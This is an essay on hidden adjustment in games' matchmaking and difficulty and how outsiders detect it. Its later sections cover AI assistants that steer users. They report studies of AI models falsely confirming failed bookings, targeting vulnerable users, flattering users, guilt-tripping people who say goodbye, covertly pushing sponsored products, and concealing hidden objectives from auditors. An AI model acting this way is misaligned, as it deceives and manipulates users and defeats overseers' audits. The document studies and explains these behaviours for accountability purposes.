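
Those records disprove a fixed cap of 50% for those three people. The system might still push players back towards 50%, since a strong player could win 71% of her games in spite of such a push. The records also fit poorly with matchmaking based only on skill. A designer at Riot Games, which Tencent owns, has explained that under skill-based matching a player's win rate settles at a level that fits her ability. For most people that should be close to 50%. Someone who still wins 71% after 2,398 games either is too good for nearly everyone available or is meeting opponents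 chosen partly on other grounds, such as rank.

The court ruled for Tencent on April 9, 2026. According to Inven Global, the court held that a matching algorithm falls outside the consumer's right to know. It also accepted that malicious users could exploit the details, which would make the game less fair, drive players away and hold back the industry. Sun announced an appeal in a live broadcast and gained 120,000 followers in a day.

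The court's worry about exploitation is a reasonable answer to Sun's request for the complete mechanism. It would be a weak answer to someone who asked only whether the matchmaker uses a player's recent results to influence the next result, or whether Tencent tunes it for fairness, playing time or sales, because no player could use a truthful "no" to cheat.

Tencent has since disclosed some of its rules voluntarily. The Chinese games site 3DM (2026) reports that a change at the end of 2025 made the matchmaker consider rank first and a measure of ability second. The share of matches in which players' ranks were within five stars of each other rose from 66.8% to 99.6%. In August 2026, after collecting more than 7,000 complaints and comments, the company added players' reputation to the criteria, so that players with clean records will no longer get teammates with a history of misconduct in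 match after match. So some players who complained about a run of terrible teammates were describing something real, though this does not show that Tencent arranged it to make them lose.

Chinese players can also try to get their money back. Guo (2026), in *More Than 240 Top-Ups in One Year*, a newspaper report in Chinese, describes a man who spent more than 56,000 yuan on equipment for an online game and sued because he kept losing. A Shanghai court refused him a refund, finding that the company had described the items adequately and that his results also depended on his skill, his internet connection and the strength of his opponents. He apparently did not argue that the company influenced whom he met. In a game with a matchmaker, though, the company chooses how strong a player's opponents are. Guo adds that under China's Civil Code a court can cancel purchases that a company obtained by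 fraud if the player can prove it, but the evidence he would need is on the company's servers.

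## How hidden adjustment is detected

Outsiders without access to a company's servers have to work from their own results, the files on their own devices, and documents that the company publishes or a court forces it to hand over.

### Why a losing streak proves little

Suspicion usually starts with a run of defeats. Suppose Ana plays 100 matches of a fair game, each independent of the others and each with a 50% chance of winning. Let q(n) be her chance of getting through n matches without ever losing five in a row. From the sixth match on, her first such run can end at match n only if she won match n − 5, lost the next five, and had no such run before that. So:

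q(n) = q(n − 1) − q(n − 6) ÷ 64

Let q be the probability that Ana has no run of five losses. The calculation starts from q = 1 for up to four matches and q = 31/32 for five. At 100 matches q is 0.19, so she has an 81% chance of at least one such run. Her chance of ten losses in a row over those 100 matches is only 4.4%, but among a million players like her, about 44,000 would have a run that long, and these players are the ones likely to complain online.

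Winning streaks mislead people too. The former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik raised concerns about the online streaks of Hikaru Nakamura, a top player who had once won 45 of 46 games and drawn the other. The chief executive of Chess.com asked a Toronto statistician to investigate. *An Investigation Into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2025) found that the streaks were well within what one would expect from a player with 57,421 games on the site. Nakamura once won 116 games in a row, but his rating averaged 3017 during that run and his opponents' averaged 1526, which gives him an expected score above 99.9% under the Elo formula.

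For each game, Rosenthal also calculated the actual score minus the score that the ratings predicted. Nakamura's raw scores were slightly correlated from one game to the next, but these differences were almost uncorrelated.

Whether a suspicious player should make the same correction for opponents' strength depends on what she suspects. If she thinks a football game makes her team miss passes, she should make the correction, because she wants to know whether she does worse than her opponents' strength would predict. If she suspects engagement-optimised matchmaking, the correction would hide it, because such matchmaking works by choosing opponents of a different strength. She would instead have to test whether the gap between her rating and her next opponent's depends on her recent results, which she can do only if the game shows ratings.

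### Testing match records

A proper test checks for one pattern, chosen before anyone looks at the data. Someone who checks 20 unrelated patterns at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

Suppose Ana suspects that her chance of winning rises from 50% to 55% after two straight losses, as it might if the company wanted to stop her from quitting. She accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The number of matches she needs is:

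n = ((1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 780

Only matches that follow two losses count, and in a fair game those are a quarter of the total, so she has to play about 3,100 matches. At ten a day, that takes more than ten months, during which she will improve and the company will probably change the game.

A hundred players could collect the same data in a few days, but pooling their results can create a false pattern. Suppose half the players always have a 60% chance of winning and the other half 40%, whatever happened before. The weaker players supply most of the double losses, so the pooled win rate after two losses is 46% instead of the overall 50%, although the game treats nobody differently after a loss. To avoid this, an analyst has to compare each player's results after losses with that same player's other results.

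Even a real change after losses may come from the player rather than the game. Sapienza et al. (2018), in *Individual performance in team-based online games*, found that people, especially novices, play worse as a session goes on. *Streaks and Coping* (2024) examined 597,680 matches by top players of *League of Legends*, a team battle game, and found small but significant links between losing streaks and worse performance. Fatigue and frustration could explain both results. Time of day also matters, because a matchmaker has fewer people to choose from late at night.

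In a player's analysis posted on DevTrackers, mid-ranked *League of Legends* players did worst when they started another match immediately after two losses. Highly ranked players did slightly better than average if they continued immediately and considerably worse after a short break, so no single correction for frustration would fit both groups. In chess, by contrast, *Investigating experiential effects in online chess using a hierarchical Bayesian analysis* found that individual players' reactions to winning and losing were close to zero. The researchers checked this by shuffling the order of each player's games to see how large an effect chance alone would produce.

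### The search for a "loser's queue"

Many *League of Legends* players believe in a "loser's queue", which supposedly gives people on a losing streak worse teammates. One player, renecotyfanboy, tested the idea by looking for the effect that such a queue should have on sequences of wins and losses. He explains in *A bit of theory* that he could not check whether teams were uneven from the start, because Riot limits how fast outsiders can request match data.

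For each of 31 ranks, renecotyfanboy collected 85 matches from each of 100 players. He then thinned the sample to match the real distribution of ranks, which left about 2,100 players and 178,500 matches. He fitted a series of Markov chains, models in which the chance of winning depends on a fixed number of previous results. A chain based on four previous results has 16 possible histories, each with its own chance of winning to estimate. He then compared how well each model predicted results left out of the fitting. He had also tested the method on simulated rigged queues, including one designed to be hard to detect, and reports that the best-fitting model for that queue used four previous results.

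The best model for the real data used only the result of the previous match. In *Application to true data*, renecotyfanboy reports that players won 50.12% of matches after a win and 49.40% after a loss, each with a margin of 0.17 points. The gap is probably real but tiny, and it can be explained without rigging. If half the players had a constant 54% chance of winning and the other half 46%, pooling their matches would produce a gap of 0.64 points, close to the observed 0.72.

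The result is also evidence against a system that helps players out of losing streaks, since wins were slightly less common after a loss. A Riot designer had raised that possibility while denying that the loser's queue exists. If the company did interfere, the designer asked in a statement quoted by EarlyGame, "wouldn't we want to give you good players so you stop losing?"

However, the test included only people who had played at least 200 matches that season, and a system meant to prevent churn might act mainly on people who play little. It used only wins and losses, so it could miss an adjustment triggered by a purchase or a week's absence. It could also miss one that affected few people. If one player in a hundred became ten percentage points less likely to win after a loss, the average would fall by only 0.1 points. The analyst concluded that a loser's queue either does not exist or is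 very inefficient, according to Mein-MMO's *LoL*. One reader replied that the analyst would convince only those who already agreed with him.

In August 2026, Riot confirmed that its matchmaker compensates for the advantage two friends have when they play together, an adjustment many players had not noticed. The compensation is larger at high ranks. Sheep Esports (2026) reports that the news revived talk of a loser's queue, for which there is still no evidence.

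### Paired test accounts

An outsider can avoid most of these confounders by setting up two groups of accounts that differ in one respect, playing them the same way, and comparing the results. The puzzle game in the 330,000-player experiment shows how hard this can be even when the effect is large.

On the first day of that experiment, people won 36.8% of rounds on ordinary boards and 50.9% on easier ones. A tester would need about 190 rounds per group to detect that difference, using the same thresholds as before and assuming that rounds are independent and that both groups play equally well on the same levels. But the company eased the boards by four different amounts, and the number of rounds needed depends heavily on which amount an account receives. The win rates below are from Ascarza and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them.

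| Size of the adjustment | Wins on ordinary boards | Wins on easier boards | Rounds needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32.7% | 35.7% | about 3,900 |
| Second | 34.7% | 42.3% | about 640 |
| Third | 35.8% | 49.1% | about 220 |
| Largest | 39.3% | 58.3% | about 110 |

The tester's own play also changes what she is measuring, because an account that reached 20 rounds in a week went back to ordinary boards at midnight. If she played all 190 rounds on one quiet account over several weeks, she could spend much of the test on ordinary boards and wrongly conclude that the game had no such system.

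She therefore needs many quiet accounts and should use each for only one day. With five lives and a 51% win rate, an account lasts about ten rounds in one sitting, so she needs 19 accounts for 190 rounds. She would first have to get each one past level 20, which took players about 46 rounds on average. That comes to about 870 rounds for all 19, or 29 hours at the game's average of two minutes a round, and she would then have to leave the accounts idle for a week. The comparison accounts are easier to run because heavy play keeps them on ordinary boards.

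The adjustment would have been harder to detect while the company was still testing the system. Only 41.8% of eligible players got easier boards then, so most of the tester's quiet accounts would have received the same kind of boards as her busy ones. The average difference between the two groups would have shrunk from 14.1 points to 5.9, and she would have needed about 1,080 rounds per group to detect it.

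Paired accounts can show that a game responds to something, such as a week of inactivity, but only if the tester thinks to vary it. She would have to buy things to learn whether the game treats buyers differently. She should also alternate between the two groups of accounts so that her own improvement doesn't distort the comparison, preferably without knowing which group each account belongs to. A company that can recognise a person from her key presses might link the accounts and treat them all as one player. Even a test that detects an adjustment would not reveal whether the company made the boards easier to relieve frustration or to sell more coins.

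### Game files and network traffic

Players can also search a game's installed files. In December 2016, players of the football game *FIFA 17* found a comment in its files describing team chemistry as "used in momentum". Others then found code for "adaptive difficulty", which raised or lowered the difficulty during a match based on measures such as shots and possession. Power Up Gaming (2016) noted that it was unclear where this code applied. TechRaptor reported that players had also found a video from the company's Spanish branch describing a morale system that strengthened or weakened footballers depending on how they were playing.

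The files showed that somebody had written rules for adjusting difficulty, but not that the rules ran in online matches between people, which is what most players were angry about. Games often contain settings for modes that a particular player never uses, or code that the developers abandoned. The company later said, in a statement quoted by SPORTbible, that the game adjusted the difficulty of computer-controlled opponents only offline, during an introductory match that set the player's starting level.

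On-screen messages can be just as ambiguous. Some players of the successor game *EA FC 24* saw "Difficulty changed to World Class" during competitive online matches. GGRecon's *EA FC 24 fans in uproar as 'evidence' of scripted games* calls this a visual glitch and says there was no evidence that it affected play. The message could have been left over from an offline mode, or it could have reflected a real change. A player could tell which only by measuring how opponents behaved before and after it appeared.

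Network traffic is more informative when the player's device carries out the adjustment. In Electronic Arts' match-three experiment, the game requested a difficulty from the company's server before every round. An investigator who could read that exchange on many phones might notice that some accounts kept receiving seeds that produce easy boards. She would still have to work out which seeds were easy, for example by playing them repeatedly, and encryption might stop her from reading the exchange.

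If the server makes the whole decision, the traffic contains only the outcome. A player receives the names of her opponents but not the churn risks used to choose them, and the prize from a loot box but not the odds. Papaya's customers received names and scores, and a made-up score looks the same as a real one. Because live services keep much of their logic on servers, inspecting files and traffic works best on the kinds of game with the least scope for personal adjustment.

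### Patents, papers and compelled documents

Documents can reveal the purpose of a hidden adjustment, which players cannot learn from play alone. Patents are the weakest documentary evidence of purpose. Tyson (2021) wrote in *EA patents Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment system in games* that Electronic Arts was considering such a system. The company replied that the uses described in its patent were only examples and did not indicate its intentions.

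A research paper is stronger evidence if it reports a test on real players. In their paper on engagement-optimised matchmaking, Chen and colleagues used only simulated players. Leaked documents could show a system in operation, but outsiders would have to confirm that they were genuine and up to date.

Courts and regulators can demand documents that a company would never publish. South Korea's Fair Trade Commission learned how Nexon's staff talked privately about hiding the odds of Cubes. Skillz obtained Papaya's internal descriptions of its bots through a lawsuit that an ordinary player could hardly have afforded. According to Tushnet's *False advertising in online games leads to over $700 million award*, the judge found that Papaya had "slow-walked and obstructed" the handover of crucial material. During the trial, Skillz discovered that Papaya had blacked out highly relevant passages as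 irrelevant to the request.

### The lawsuit over Electronic Arts' sports games

Three people sued EA to try to settle the long argument over whether *FIFA* adjusts its difficulty in response to how players perform. EA had already denied this several times. PC Gamer's *FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' lawsuit dropped after plaintiffs talk to EA's engineers* reports that the game's creative director said in 2017 that there "absolutely isn't" such a system. When players began studying EA's patent and research paper, a community manager said that *FIFA* did not use the technology, according to GamesRadar's *EA releases statement refuting claims of dynamic difficulty in FIFA 19*.

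The plaintiffs filed *Zajonc et al. v. Electronic Arts Inc* as a proposed class action in a California federal court on November 9, 2020. It covered the 2017 to 2021 editions of *FIFA*, *Madden NFL* and *NHL*. In these games' most popular mode, Ultimate Team, people assemble a team from cards representing real athletes, each with a rating out of 99. They can buy packs of random cards, but cards for the best athletes are extremely rare. The complaint alleged that the company secretly made highly rated athletes play below their ratings, so that customers thought their teams were weaker than they were and bought more packs.

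This would have been a particularly profitable form of covert steering, but the complaint relied mainly on inference. The company owned a patent on difficulty adjustments that were "undetectable by a user", it made money when people bought packs, and it had not disclosed any such system. The complaint contained no measurements of matches and no internal documents. It listed whether the company used the technology at all among the questions for the court to decide.

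The plaintiffs argued that they could not determine whether future games adjusted the difficulty, because the mechanism was partly designed to stay hidden. That is a good reason to let a court look inside the company, but it does not make the accusation more likely to be true. If players would see the same thing with or without a hidden system, their failure to find one supports neither side.

Electronic Arts called the claims "baseless". The plaintiffs voluntarily dismissed the case on February 11, 2021, three months after filing it, according to PocketGamer.biz's *'Dynamic Difficulty' class-action lawsuit against EA gets dropped*. EA said in *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment* that it had given the plaintiffs detailed technical information and let them speak to its engineers, and that this had confirmed that Ultimate Team contained no dynamic difficulty adjustment.

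Rock Paper Shotgun's *Lawsuit alleging FIFA 'dynamic difficulty' shenanigans has been dropped* (2021) pointed out that the withdrawal does not prove the plaintiffs changed their minds, since suing a huge company is very expensive. But lawyers who had found a hidden system behind pack sales would have had a strong reason to continue, so the withdrawal is meaningful evidence in the company's favour, and better evidence than another bare denial.

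Outsiders cannot check the company's announcement, because it did not include the technical information and no court ruled on the facts. Its denial of "anything similar" to difficulty adjustment also covered only Ultimate Team matches, while one plaintiff had bought *Madden* for a son who played single-player modes. An independent expert could have examined the software and published the conclusions without revealing the code, which would have done more to reassure the millions of players who were not party to the case.

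### How the known cases came to light

| Case | Who suspected it | Best evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexon's changes to the odds of Cubes | Players, who pooled their results | Odds that Nexon published in 2021, then the regulator's findings in 2024 | More than 10 years to the odds, 13 to the findings |
| Papaya's bots | Customers by 2021, Skillz in 2023 | Internal documents from Skillz's lawsuit | About 7 years from the first bots to the verdict |
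| Activision's test of looser skill matching | No known outside detection | The company's own technical paper | Under a year |
| Easier boards in the unnamed puzzle game | No known outside detection | A research article in 2025 | Unknown, as the article does not give the year of the test |
| Alleged adjustment in Electronic Arts' sports games | Players, by 2016 at the latest | None that confirms it; the plaintiffs withdrew | 4 years from the file search to the withdrawal |
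| Alleged loser's queue in *League of Legends* | Players | None that confirms it; the test of 178,500 matches found almost no effect | Unresolved |

In all four confirmed cases, the decisive evidence came from inside the company. Activision and the puzzle company's research partners published theirs voluntarily. Nexon disclosed its evidence under pressure from protesters, and Papaya did so under pressure from a court. Suspicious players helped start the Nexon case, but their statistics did not settle it.

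Skillz took about three years to get from suspicion to a verdict, even though it was a rival with expert witnesses and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. The delays in the table probably understate the usual delay, because the table includes only systems that somebody eventually exposed. A company that adjusted its game modestly, did not lie about it and took no business from a litigious competitor might never be exposed.

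## AI systems that adjust to their users

At the end of their paper on engagement-optimised matchmaking, Chen and colleagues at Electronic Arts wrote that the same method could connect friends on a social network or pair pupils with tutors in online education. A tutoring company that used it could give its most entertaining tutor to whichever pupil seemed closest to cancelling, and a dull one to a more patient pupil. A company that runs an AI assistant or a companion chatbot can change the replies directly, so it doesn't need to pair its users with anyone.

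### The loop in a conversation

An assistant's model of its user can be a list of saved memories, a profile, or just the conversation so far. The assistant can adjust how it words a reply, which options it mentions, how much effort it puts into each option, and when it asks questions or makes offers.

| Part of the loop | Puzzle game | Assistant or companion | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| User model | Attempts, purchases, days since the last session | Saved memories, past chats, profile | Clicks, saves, time spent |
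| Levers | Boards, extra moves, offers | Wording, selection, effort, timing | Which items to show, and in what order |
| Objective | Rounds played, sales | Ratings, return visits, subscriptions, advertising | Return visits, time spent, advertising |
| Control group | Players on ordinary boards | Users of the previous version | Users of the previous ranking |

Suppose Ana tells a companion app at midnight that she is going to bed, and the app has stored a note that she worries about her sister. An app tuned to her plans would wish her good night, while one tuned to increase messages per day might ask how her sister is. That question sounds kind, and at noon it might be, so Ana can't tell from it which objective the company chose.

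Recommenders, which choose the posts or products a person sees, already work this way. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), researchers tune Pinterest's home feed for what people do later as well as for the next click. They test each change in randomised trials, as the puzzle companies did, and judge it by time spent and by the number of people active each day, week and month.

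### Software trained to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) gave an early demonstration in very simple games. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate how people choose, trained a second program against the imitation until it could push choices in a given direction, and then tried that program on people. In one game, people repeatedly picked one of two options and sometimes won a reward. The program decided when each option would give a reward, but it had to schedule the same number of rewards for both. People still picked the program's target option about 70% of the time, and checking only the totals would not have revealed the bias.

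A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, can act in far more ways. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with a small, freely available model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards replies the users liked and away from ones they disliked, then collected new conversations and repeated the process.

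In one setting, the simulated user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error. After training, the model often told them the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. When only 2% of users did so, the model came to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The simulated users' backgrounds hinted at who was gullible, but the result did not depend on those hints.

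Training for approval taught this AI system both to recognise vulnerable users and to treat them differently, without anyone writing a rule about them. A game company that wants to treat vulnerable players differently has to build a player model and decide what to do with its predictions.

The obvious safeguards did not work reliably. Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model then discouraged people from booking at all, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) showed no difference between the original model and the one that targeted 2% of users. When a model wrote out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always presented the harmful advice as good for the user.

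All the users were simulated, and the researchers gave some of them exploitable tastes. The experiment therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often such results occur in commercial products.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A milder case occurred in a real product five months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The company had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

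OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as accuracy and safety. For this update it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the developer Simon Willison, quotes the company's first, shorter explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

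OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But that test measured approval, and people often approve of flattery. The company's automated tests also looked good, though none of those it required before release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable ratings.

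El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, got a comparable result with simulated audiences. They trained models to win customers, votes and attention, and explicitly instructed them to stay truthful. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%. These are relative increases, so even a large one can be small in absolute terms if the starting rate was low.

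The definition of steering used for games requires intent. OpenAI intended to reward replies that users liked, but it says it did not intend the flattery. Intent matters for detection as well as for blame. Skillz could prove its case with documents in which Papaya's staff discussed their bots. A court that demanded OpenAI's documents might find no plan to flatter anyone, only a reward signal that looked reasonable and concerns from a few testers. Whether OpenAI intended the flattery matters much less to a user who has already acted on the chatbot's encouragement.

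### Training for engagement on purpose

Meta lets users create and talk to AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and it set out to make people chat more. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind these characters. The stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is how regularly the average user engages during a week, and depth is how much people engage, counting only those who engage at all.

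For each version, Meta trained separate models to score replies. The main scores were based on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted what a user would do next. Meta selected training examples using predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would write again within ten minutes. It then trained the chat model towards high-scoring replies and compared it with the previous version for seven days, usually giving each version 10% of traffic.

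Seven of the eight versions released to the public raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. In the eighth, the scoring model rated the new version's replies higher in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but depth fell by 2.9%. The company had trained that version to score well instead of to please users. It now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

The ten-minute window has the same weakness as Electronic Arts' eight-hour definition of churn. A reply counts as a failure if it settles a user's worry and she puts down her phone. But Nie and colleagues also trained the model to follow users' instructions, and the share of replies that violated them fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so some of the extra chatting may reflect better characters. The published engagement figures can't separate the two explanations. A label saying that a character is AI would not tell users what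 its replies are tuned for.

Slingshot AI used a similar method on users of Ash, its mental health support chatbot. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to search thousands of conversations for patterns and propose up to three new versions of Ash's long written instructions. After clinical experts reviewed the proposals, the company tried them on users for about 48 hours and kept the version that brought the most people back the next day, unless it did worse on tests for safety and sycophancy.

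After eight rounds, the measured gains compounded to a 29.4% increase in next-day retention. That figure is too high because the company kept whichever version happened to look best. If three new versions were no better than the old one and each measurement were typically off by 3% in either direction, the best of the three would look about 2.5% better on average. Eight such rounds would compound to an apparent gain of more than 20%. Zhu and colleagues corrected for this and estimated a real gain of 13.2%. A gain of that size would raise next-day retention from 40% to about 45%, for example.

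Game designers can reasonably hope that players return tomorrow, but a person who has recovered may rightly stop using a mental health app. Zhu and colleagues call retention a convenient proxy. They defend it because people who used Ash more also improved more on a standard depression questionnaire, and because too few users stay long enough to measure lasting benefits. But people may stay because they are already improving. The company kept no lasting control group on the original instructions, because its policy forbids leaving users on a version the company believes is worse. It therefore can't compare users' health under the original and revised instructions after a year.

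Both companies intended the objective but only partly intended the tactics. Meta's engineers did not write the characters' replies, and no reviewer at Slingshot edited the agents' proposals by hand. Slingshot's clinicians at least read the new instructions before they reached users, but nobody can read through a trained model in the same way.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, a marketing researcher at Harvard Business School, and two co-authors found that users said goodbye before leaving in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations on three chatbot systems. The software can use a farewell to detect that a user is about to leave, without a churn model.

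*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports a test of six popular apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and sent a farewell after four exchanges with a companion. Two people then classified 200 replies from each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used guilt, curiosity, pressure or a similar tactic, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. None of the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, did so.

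The researchers then tested such replies on about 1,160 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then sent a farewell as instructed. Each participant received one of six replies and could then leave or continue. In a separate experiment, 1,137 others read the exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
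|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| There is one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| The companion grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| The user has not answered yet | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| The companion needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The promise of one more thing held people longest, and it did not make them significantly more inclined to quit the app for good. Like a near miss in a puzzle, it makes stopping feel like leaving something unfinished. In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, it raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked equally well after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. In a sample of people who answered any of the manipulative replies, 75.4% said again that they wanted to leave, and a company that measured engagement by counting messages would have included these polite attempts to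 leave.

But the best tactic gained only about 80 seconds in a single paid session, and the experiments did not measure whether anyone came back the next day.

The audit also does not show why the apps replied as they did. A company may have instructed its app to delay users' departures, or the tactic may have emerged from training for engagement without anyone asking for it. On services where users create the characters, the author may have wanted a clingy companion. The audit found no such tactics in Flourish, which is consistent with De Freitas and colleagues' view that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour, but Flourish is only one app.

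Training on chat logs could produce such behaviour. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. This doesn't show that romance prolongs conversations, because attached users probably send more romantic messages and also talk for longer. But software trained to give the kinds of replies that precede long conversations would give more romantic ones, whether or not romance was the cause.

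### Advertising inside the answer

Advertising gives companies a more direct reason to steer users. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Google extended advertising to its AI-written search summaries on desktop in May 2025 and that OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. Neither launch shows that advertisers can alter the text of an answer, but experiments show what could happen if a company let them.

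In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others talked to one of five leading AI models.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
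|---|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, with sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, with the model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference by itself. Sponsored choices more than doubled when the models were told to persuade, and the five models did not differ significantly.

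The models did this largely by putting more effort into describing sponsored books. They wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they often attached warnings to the others or described them flatly. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model disparaged the alternatives. A shopper can discount an enthusiastic description, but she can't see the better description that the model might have written for another book.

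Disclosure did little to protect people. With labels and a warning, the share choosing a sponsored book fell by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Researchers had not run a game study in which they told players that a company adjusted the game to sell them something, but this experiment comes close. The comparison between groups is imperfect because the researchers recruited the labelled group in February and the unlabelled one in January. The low detection score may also mean that some people saw the labels but did not regard labelled promotion as bias.

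Models told to hide their aim promoted sponsored books less forcefully, and sold fewer of them, than models whose promotion was labeled. A company that cared only about sales would have done better to disclose the promotion.

Salvi and colleagues did not find that steered participants valued their books less. These participants turned down a dollar to keep their book about as often as everyone else, though roughly five percentage points fewer did so once they learned about the persuasion. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and real sponsors may be selling something worse or more expensive. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much.

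Users may not object to adjustments they don't notice. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises a study by Tang and colleagues in which 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised advertisements in a chatbot's answers, and sometimes preferred answers that contained undisclosed advertisements.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An outsider can use paired accounts to test whether a chatbot adjusts to its users, much as a player can test a game. The tester gives two accounts different histories, perhaps one of a confident user and one of a lonely user, and asks both the same questions. Because a chatbot's replies vary at random, the tester has to repeat each question many times. The people who rate the replies shouldn't know which account produced them.

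Williams and colleagues tested the model they had trained with 2% exploitable users on two cases that differed only in the user's character traits. It encouraged one user's harmful wish but not the other's. They knew what to vary because they had designed the training. An auditor who tried 100 random user profiles would have a 13% chance of including none of the exploitable 2%. The companion-app audit used new accounts or fresh conversations to keep old chats from affecting the replies, so it could not show whether the apps treated long-standing users differently.

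Researchers can measure how well such searches work by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known flaws in the software that scored its replies, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model could inspect its internals and training data, and they found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

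Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour. The behaviours included flattery, self-promotion and drawing users into emotional attachment. The investigator made ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

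| Investigation | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues, three teams | Internals and training data | All three found the objective |
| Marks and colleagues, one team | Conversation only | Failed |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, basic agent | Conversation only | 35.5% of investigations succeeded |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | Raw text for the model to continue, with many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% succeeded |

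Access to the models' internals did not always help. One tool altered their internal activity to make them more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the models then confessed to things they had not done. On the kind of model hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

The agent reliably found flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding through conversation alone because they showed up in ordinary replies, which is encouraging for anyone checking a companion app. But chatting rarely helped it discover that a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, which is the closest case to steering tailored to the individual. When a tool made this model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16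 attempts on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

An auditor with deeper access can do much better when she knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model an additional "honest" personality that comments on each reply after the model has given it. On the model from Anthropic's auditing game, this method detected the concealed exploits with 96% accuracy. An auditor can use it only if she can train the model herself.

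These success rates may be too optimistic for commercial products. The investigators knew there was something to find, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than one that emerges gradually. An investigator of a commercial chatbot also has to decide whether a difference in replies is suspicious. A good assistant should answer a child and a doctor differently, so a difference between two accounts doesn't show whose interest the adaptation serves.

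### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Companies that make games and companies that make chatbots share objectives such as retention, can treat each user differently, and have control groups that outsiders lack. The comparison is weaker for recognising steering. The puzzle company could compare easier boards with ordinary ones because the game had a standard way of dealing tiles, but a conversation has no equivalent baseline. Nobody can identify the reply Ana would have received if no one had tried to influence her, because the developer has already trained the chatbot to give replies that please somebody.

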